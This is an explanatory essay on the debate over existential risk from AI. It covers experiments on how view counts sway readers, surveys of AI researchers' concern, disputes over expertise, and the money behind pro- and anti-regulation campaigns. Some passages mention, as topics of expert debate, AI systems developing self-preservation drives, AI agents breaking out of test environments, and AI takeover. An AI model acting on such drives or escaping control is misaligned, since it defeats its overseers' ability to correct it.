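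The planted down-votes mostly failed to lower scores. They attracted more down-votes, but even more up-votes from readers who seemed to want to correct an unfair score. Duncan Watts, who had worked on the music experiment, told MIT News that this might reflect a friendly habit on that site rather than a general rule.

The planted votes apparently changed some users' opinions. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports that the same groups of users gave a larger proportion of up-votes to comments that had received the treatment. There was little sign that the planted votes had worked by drawing in a different crowd, such as users who vote everything up. This is stronger evidence of influence on judgment than the song downloads provide, though voting for a comment takes much less thought than deciding whether an argument about extinction is sound.

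Readers often followed the crowd in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers did not find this in discussions of economics, information technology or general news. They don't know why the topics differed. A thread accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives could belong under politics, business or technology, so the experiment gives no clear basis for predicting whether its readers would follow the crowd.

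The experiment suggests that early support can matter more than its size would indicate. Coxon's thread and Andreessen's essay both had plenty of early support. Neither launch can be rerun without it, so nobody knows how far they would have spread on their merits.

### What is still untested

View and like counts have only a small effect on what an individual reader believes, and in several experiments the effect was undetectable. They affect clicking, voting and sharing more consistently, which can determine which of several similar posts becomes famous. These findings come from experiments with songs, headlines, short posts, comments and videos about vaping, not long arguments about AI.

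The effect could be weaker or stronger for a podcast than for a headline. Someone who has listened to an investor for two hours knows much more about how that person reasons than they could learn from a number. But few people can check claims about how advanced AI will behave, and those who can't may rely more on signs that others believe the claims. Counts may also have most of their effect before the podcast begins, by helping listeners choose it over a less popular one. Experiments that assign everyone the same recording would miss that effect.

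The experiments also didn't test very large counts. Fakey's counts and Cho's both stopped at a million, while Coxon's thread had 169 million views within a week. Above a million, the effect might keep growing or level off, or readers might become suspicious, as they seem to have been of the 4,000 retweets.

Most of these experiments also measured reactions immediately, so they don't show how beliefs change over time. A reader who sees the same viral claim every day for a month might come to believe it, or might forget it as soon as the next controversy starts.

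Researchers could fill some of these gaps with an essay such as Andreessen's and an equally long warning about AI. They would remove the authors' names, show each reader a random view count or none, and ask before and after the reading how likely an AI catastrophe is. They would also ask whether particular conclusions follow from the reasons given, since a reader can find an essay credible without noticing a gap in its logic. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.185, they would need about 460 readers in each group, and for an effect half that size, about 1,800. Comparable experiments with a two-hour podcast would be expensive, mainly because researchers would have to pay participants to listen to the end.

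## Surveys of experts: who is worried and what they know

People who know the research on AI safety tend to be more worried about AI than people who don't, though the link is weak. Learning about the subject may make people worry, which would count against commentators who dismiss the danger without studying it. It may also be that people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

### Familiarity and concern

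Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their knowledge of AI safety and their views on it. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

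Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's example of a robot that has a reason to stay switched on until it has fetched the coffee. Only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard the name "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

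Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

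However, a vocabulary test is an imperfect measure of knowledge. About half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. That is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, so many of them had evidently met the idea or worked it out without knowing its name. People can also know an idea well and reject it. LeCun, for example, debated instrumental convergence with Russell publicly online in 2019 and remained unconvinced.

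### Does studying the risk cause the worry?

The main objection to Field's interpretation is that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, that half of the worried ones and a tenth of the others read the safety literature, and that reading it never changes anyone's mind. The readers will then consist of 100 worried people and 80 unworried ones, so 56 percent of them will be worried, compared with 12 percent of the non-readers. A survey would show a strong link between knowledge and concern, even though the knowledge had no effect.

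Field's sample contains an extreme case of this. The professional safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average rating for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, while the academics' was 3.27. If those seven knew instrumental convergence well, and familiarity made no difference among everyone else, the correlation for the whole sample would still be roughly −0.15 to −0.2. Most of the reported link could therefore come from these seven people.

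*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such self-selection can be. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the people who chose to attend gave an average probability of 50.5 percent to extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers answering a similar question in a 2023 survey averaged 16.2 percent.

One part of Field's survey could in principle separate cause from selection. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short text to read and asked for their opinions before and after. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. A few minutes of reading is also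 a poor test of how knowing a subject well affects concern.

Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a more demanding test, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom had excellent records as forecasters, and had them read and debate the arguments for weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the typical skeptic put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved far. The skeptics had heard the arguments at length from people who believed them, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they remained skeptical. But the organizers chose the participants because they disagreed, and a typical machine learning researcher who has given the matter little thought might be easier to persuade.

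Field's data therefore can't resolve the objection. They do show that many AI experts have not studied the case for concern, which matters when one of them dismisses it.

### What thousands of AI researchers answered

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group with a particular interest in existential risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One version of a question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

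The mean, 16.2 percent, is higher than the median, 5 percent, because a large minority gave much higher figures. Half the researchers answered 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A headline saying that AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent is accurate about the median but leaves out how much they disagree.

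Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, gives several reasons to doubt that this produced the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Most respondents were paid, which should attract people who don't care about the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 percent.

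That last result makes it hard to attribute the headline figure to a few activists. It also complicates Field's account, because researchers who had barely considered the subject were not dismissing the danger. But 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't respond, and nobody knows how they would have answered.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replies that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Three differently worded questions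 about extinction had median answers of 5 or 10 percent.

Other answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. These two events are nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the 2047 date had been 2060 in the previous year's survey. People whose forecasts vary this much probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

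AI Impacts asked researchers similar questions in 2016 and 2022, and their median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was at least 5 percent both times. Researchers were therefore concerned before ChatGPT and the publicity of 2023.

### A different question and a much smaller number

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 people who had posted papers on AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They did not ask for probabilities. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. About 3 percent named existential risk, which the researchers present as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives in politics and the press.

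It usefully corrects the idea that most AI researchers spend their days worrying about extinction, but it is consistent with a median estimate of 5 percent. Someone who gives extinction those odds may still worry more about something that is almost certain to happen. Similarly, many drivers would name traffic as their main worry, but few of them would think seat belts are pointless.

The figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They gave alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment their own categories, separate from existential risk. Together the five categories come to at most 12 percent. Malicious use is also a main AI safety concern, though many who named it probably had fraud or propaganda in mind rather than a catastrophe.

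O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace objects to the British survey's low response rate. The survey team's figure of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, while Grace's figure of 4 percent counts only the responses the team analyzed. At either rate, people who liked the subject enough to answer an unpaid survey could easily be overrepresented.

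Both of these surveys took place before the incidents of 2026. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers chose this small group, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could favor this because of concerns about jobs or concentrated power, without expecting a catastrophe.

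### Experts and the public

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with members of the British public whom the Office for National Statistics had surveyed in 2023:

| View of AI | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
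| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The researchers came from 92 countries, so the comparison is rough, but those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. In a 2025 report, the Pew Research Center found the same pattern in the United States, where 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

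Researchers and the public differ mostly about AI's benefits. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about harms, both groups agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a 2025 paper and found that 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. Expertise seems to make people more hopeful without removing their worry, which doesn't fit the view that people panic about AI because they are ignorant of it.

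The views of the public and of researchers on extinction can't be compared precisely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from another poll two weeks earlier. These polls measure how many people are concerned, whereas AI Impacts asked researchers how likely extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned. The polls also came within weeks of Coxon's resignation, while the researchers answered before the attack on Hugging Face.

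Public concern has also become political. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, those figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups saw the same advances in AI and could read about the same incidents, so greater knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain why only liberals became more concerned.

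Frightened people don't necessarily favor extreme measures. The headline finding of *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News' report on another 2026 poll, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Which expertise counts?

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes how people who are competent in one field often pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel prize in chemistry, spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer, but medical trials mostly failed to support his claims. Such trespassers have trouble noticing their mistakes because a person needs some competence in a field to recognize incompetence in it. They may also sound convincing to outsiders, who remember a prize like Pauling's but forget which field it was in.

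Some commentators on AI are confident about questions outside their expertise. An investor who has been right about software companies may feel equally sure about how a trained model will behave, and a novelist who fears AI may be just as sure that the investor is wrong. In a 2021 survey of skeptics' arguments, written before his longer one with Ambartsoumean, Yampolskiy complains about "non-experts" on both sides. He notes that people ignore business executives and lawyers about cancer but listen to web developers and psychologists about AI safety.

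Yampolskiy's second category is the "wrong experts", AI researchers who know a lot about building AI but little about its safety. He compares them to a cement specialist, whose expertise doesn't qualify them to decide where a building's emergency exits should go. Field quotes the argument with approval, and the results on instrumental convergence give it some support.

This argument can disqualify anyone who disagrees. If LeCun and Ng are the wrong experts, the right ones are AI safety researchers, and most people enter that field because they think the danger is serious. A vote among them would show a consensus whether or not the danger is real, just as astrologers would vote that astrology works. Yampolskiy partly does this when he defines denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and when he lists under "biased objections" the observation that most AI researchers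 aren't worried. In the later survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify skepticism "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they assume from the start that the skeptics are mistaken.

The rule would also exclude people whom the worried side likes to quote. Hinton became known for working out how neural networks learn, and Coxon worked on pretraining. Skeptics make a similar argument, that safety researchers don't understand real systems. There is a little evidence for that too, since Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Accepting Ball's claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable would exclude most of the remaining experts.

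Ballantyne describes some questions as hybrids, meaning that no single field has all the evidence and skills needed to answer them. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is one such question. The answer depends on how trained models behave, how secure computer systems are, how companies respond to competition, and how governments and armies react in an emergency. Almost everyone who answers confidently is therefore making some judgments outside their own expertise.

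In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI, without any sudden takeover, draw only superficially on sociology, history and political science. He says they include many processes that worsen the damage but hardly any in which people notice what is happening, organize and resist. He expects serious social conflict over AI, so he doesn't conclude that the future is safe. His criticism shows how someone with no experience of training models can find a real gap in an argument about AI risk.

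Forecasting is another relevant skill. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with outstanding records gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3 percent. The forecasters also gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. In July 2025, two companies' systems reached the gold medal standard. The specialists' forecast was better, but both groups thought the event was very unlikely, and one mathematics contest is weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

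Even people who work on similar systems disagree. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies took the idea of explosive growth in AI capabilities more seriously than academics did. Apart from the company researchers' financial ties, which are a separate matter, they may have learned something from unreleased models that academics can't see, or they may have absorbed the beliefs of the people around them.

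A reasonable rule is to match the expert to the claim. A security researcher is well placed to judge whether an AI agent can break out of a test environment, but a military historian is better placed to judge whether it could then defeat an army. A commentator with no relevant training can still be worth hearing on either question if they have read the specialists' findings and respond to them.

### Where the two sides part

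*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the step of the argument that divides well-informed people. It covers 491 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose host interviews scientists and technology executives for hours at a time. Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and to break the reasoning into chains, each with a conclusion and the premises that support it.

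The premises were sorted into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgments and definitions. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these unstated premises.

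On existential risk, the researchers compared optimistic chains of reasoning with pessimistic ones, for a total of 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The models then looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, each type's share of the disagreements would match its share of the premises. It didn't:

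| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what will cause what. They disagreed much less about the current facts or what is worth protecting, and a small share of the disagreements were about definitions.

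LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared on separate episodes, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what today's systems can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures along the way, as they developed spam filters in response to spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks a single failure could be final. Learning more about current models would not settle their disagreement about future systems, which may be why two people can both know the subject thoroughly and reach opposite conclusions.

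The method is limited because one host chose all the guests, and people may give reasons on a podcast that differ from the ones that persuaded them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they didn't check the later step of classifying the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also don't judge whether any premise is true. Still, their main result agrees with that of Rosenberg and colleagues, who had people argue directly for weeks.

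### Informed dissent

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are well-informed researchers who disagree with the alarm about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote "AI as Normal Technology", a paper that Prospect called important but "much less hyped" than predictions of AI catastrophe. Bommasani has studied the transparency of AI companies at Stanford. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, the three reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the view that little needs to change.

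They accept that AI will transform society and that the models will keep improving fast, but they expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend on how quickly organizations and people adapt. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and win the trust of patients. In their earlier paper, Kapoor and Narayanan compared this with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

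The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as proofs and much of programming, and its performance on open-ended tasks, such as running an organization. If the gap persists, AI could automate much of AI research and still be poor at the planning and persuasion that a takeover would require. They take the automation of research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to attacks and accidents, whatever their source.

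This argument makes specific claims that the other side can dispute, and it doesn't depend on calling anyone hysterical. A critic can reply that slow adoption by hospitals offers little protection against agents that cause trouble inside an AI company, where adoption is already fast, or that hacking, which is dangerous enough, is one of the tasks that a computer can check. The argument would weaken if AI systems began to do well on long, open-ended projects, and strengthen if the gap kept growing while the models improved at mathematics. In Koçak and colleagues' terms, this is a disagreement about causes and forecasts.

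### What a survey can establish

Surveys show that some AI researchers are worried about extinction. Grace gives a modest reason for asking them about it. People used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried, and the public could take some comfort from that if it were true. Commentators who imply that only outsiders, science fiction fans or a few companies' executives are worried are factually wrong.

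The surveys don't establish whether the concern is correct. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds. Agreement among forecasters wouldn't solve either problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median estimate of 10 percent, with 90 percent of their answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models agree far more closely than human researchers do, but they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is hardly evidence about the danger. Researchers are more independent, but they read one another's work and have no more experience of superintelligent machines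 than anyone else. Surveying more of them would make the median more precise but no more likely to be right.

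## Who pays for the commentary and what a motive shows

People with large stakes in AI are paying to influence what the public hears about it. Some fund campaigns against AI regulation and its supporters, and others fund warnings about AI's dangers. Election filings record part of this spending, and reporters have traced some of the rest.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of political groups launched in August 2025 to oppose strict AI laws, is the best-funded of these efforts. Its central group is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, reports that the network hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat a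 senator skeptical of cryptocurrency in 2024.

Four people gave 93 percent of the $80.8 million in donations listed in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, gives a higher figure of $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. In April 2026, the network put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The totals may cover different dates or count different groups.

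Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override the states' AI laws. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting from it, and that their network would be "the counterforce". Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, argued that America could lose its economic strength and national security because of bad policy. These claims are about the effects of laws, so an economist could examine them without knowing who paid to publicize them.

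The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs ads about issues instead of candidates. It does not have to name its donors, so its political spending counts as "dark money". When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Vlasto and Moffatt said they would promote the opportunities AI creates and challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

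Much of the election advertising has nothing to do with AI. Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat, describes one ad that praises a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that praises a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's money paid for both. Such ads can help elect friendly politicians, but they aren't meant to persuade anyone that AI is safe.

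OpenAI denies that the network speaks for it. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that OpenAI has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that the company doesn't direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. But Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. Both could be right only if OpenAI gave to a nonprofit or made a donation after June 1, when it published the denial. Trackers sometimes credit personal gifts to the donor's company, as Citation Needed does, which may explain the discrepancy.

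### Influencers and tracked links

In May 2026, *WIRED* reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes the findings. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. Some of the posts were labeled as advertising, but it wasn't always clear who had paid. In the second phase, marketing agencies offered creators thousands of dollars per video to warn that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, privacy and security. The agencies suggested scripts that creators could deliver while cooking or looking after children.

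Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages. Viewers need to know when a creator's opinion is an advertisement, even though supporters of the message are right that competition with China is real. In a June statement, OpenAI criticized "astroturfing", which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.

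Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, describes another operation. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, identified more than 80 influencers on X who, over more than a year, had probably received money to promote articles, most of which favored the AI industry.

Dowdell found them through their links. Each influencer's post contained a short link that sent the reader's browser to an address at mycreator.studio and then, almost instantly, to the article. The intermediate address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, so that each influencer's clicks could be counted. Click tracking is routine, but the website receiving the visitor usually does it, and here a third party did. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most of the posts had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen of the campaigns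 were related to it.

Several pieces of evidence connect the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers. Many of the links ended at web addresses that listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Links from another domain, which *WIRED* had traced to the firm in 2022, had also passed through mycreator.studio. An archived 2023 copy of the firm's software contained contract terms promising creators fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of these links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm.

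The promoted articles most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Some attacked "AI doomers", and most of the others opposed regulation or otherwise defended the industry. Only three took a cautious view of AI.

The links are strong evidence that the posts belonged to organized campaigns. Dowdell infers that the influencers received money for the posts. This is very likely, because Urban Legend's business is paying people for clicks. It is much harder to tell who hired Urban Legend. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, but a company can benefit from a campaign it didn't pay for.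 Urban Legend declined to comment.

Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to make AI companies more accountable, so it has a motive to embarrass the industry's allies. That is a good reason to check the investigation. Dowdell has published the data, so readers can examine the links themselves.

Hidden payments mislead readers about how many people have reached an opinion independently. Ten endorsements paid for by one client are closer to a single advertisement than to ten separate opinions. The influencers may still believe what they post, since a sponsor would look for people who already agree.

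### Money behind the warnings

AI safety groups also depend on rich donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies. The field's largest funder has long been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, has funded many safety groups and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in it.

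A critic can fairly ask whether these donors favor research and policies that would help Anthropic. But their investments don't give them a simple motive to spread fear. Anthropic might gain from a reputation for caution, but it would lose heavily if AI development halted, as some safety groups want.

Safety groups also pay video creators, which can greatly increase their reach. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the popular program *SciShow* that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI's message reached so many people because those creators already had large audiences. Some of the videos it has worked on with creators have titles as sensational as its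 critics' writing, such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

ControlAI says in its defense that working with creators has helped it reach more people. The Future of Life Institute openly invites creators to apply for funding and says it wants to "spark broader conversations" about the risks of increasingly powerful AI. It especially wants creators who would cover AI safety regularly. In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026), another nonprofit, announced three initiatives to mobilize creators, including people in the music industry. Recruiting creators publicly is more honest than hiring them secretly, but someone who sees a single video may not know about the program, so the video itself still needs a label.

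Leading the Future's main political opponent is Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards. Like Build American AI, it doesn't have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Like Leading the Future, it finances separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans, and Koltai found that those super PACs also ran ads that seemed to favor or oppose Trump depending on the audience.

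Anthropic (2026) has disclosed two gifts of $20 million each to Public First Action for public education and policy work. The terms forbid using the money to influence an election, but the gifts could still free other money for that purpose. Suppose a group plans to spend $20 million from other donors on education. If it then receives $20 million that it can spend only on education, it can move the original $20 million to election campaigns without breaking the terms. The restriction makes a difference only if the group would otherwise have spent less than $20 million on education. Whether Public First Action moved money in this way is not public.

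Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Employees fund the company's separate political committee, AnthroPAC, through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

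The two networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives the sums that appear in the last row of this table:

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law | Stronger safeguards |
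| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Reported funds | $80.8 million to over $140 million | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Nonprofit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on the Bores race | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

In that race, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as the industry's side, so these contests do not always pit a rich industry against activists with little money. Bores lost anyway, to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

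### Can a company profit from warning about its own product?

Critics who call AI safety concerns a marketing ploy usually think AI companies benefit from fear in one of two ways. Fear may attract customers and investors by making the product sound powerful. It may also lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, much as bootleggers profited from the limits on alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds.

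Anthropic's announcement of its second gift to Public First Action gives critics some material for the first theory. The company states that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and warns that such models could threaten hospitals and the energy grid in the wrong hands. A bank that needs better computer security could easily read this as a recommendation for the model. But a model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities would be useful to both banks and criminals, so the commercial appeal doesn't make the warning false.

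Amodei answered the second theory in October 2025 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

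The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic supported SB 53 to crush startups, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic wanted an advantage over its larger rivals. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and a company that already does so has less to change than one that doesn't. Anthropic also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. But it now wants governments to be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and that power could be used against Anthropic. Each proposal has different winners and losers, so critics have to examine the text of each one.

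The industry's political spending also counts against the idea that fear is simply good for business. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans have given at least $75 million to oppose strict AI laws, while Anthropic and Amodei have given about $41 million to the side that wants stronger safeguards. If talk of catastrophe mainly enriched AI companies, people with large stakes in those companies would have little reason to pay for a "counterforce". They might like the publicity and dislike only the laws that follow, but if warnings lead to such laws, warning the public is a risky way to make money.

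Inc. (2026) reported that some OpenAI employees have made donations that go against Brockman's position. Sneha Revanur, the president of the AI policy group Encode, told the magazine that the people building the technology can best see its current risks and are worried. She also thought the donations showed that employees felt free to oppose their leaders. Her role at Encode means she is not a neutral interpreter. Still, employees who own shares in an AI company could lose money if strict laws pass, so their donations are fairly good evidence that their worry is sincere, though they don't show whether the employees are right about the danger.

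### A reason to check and a reason to reject

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting or accepting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he imagined a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but experiments later confirmed that benzene molecules are rings.

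A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that could bias what someone says, whether or not it does. It is a good reason to check a claim before believing it. A critic who concludes from the conflict alone that the claim is false, without checking it, commits the genetic fallacy.

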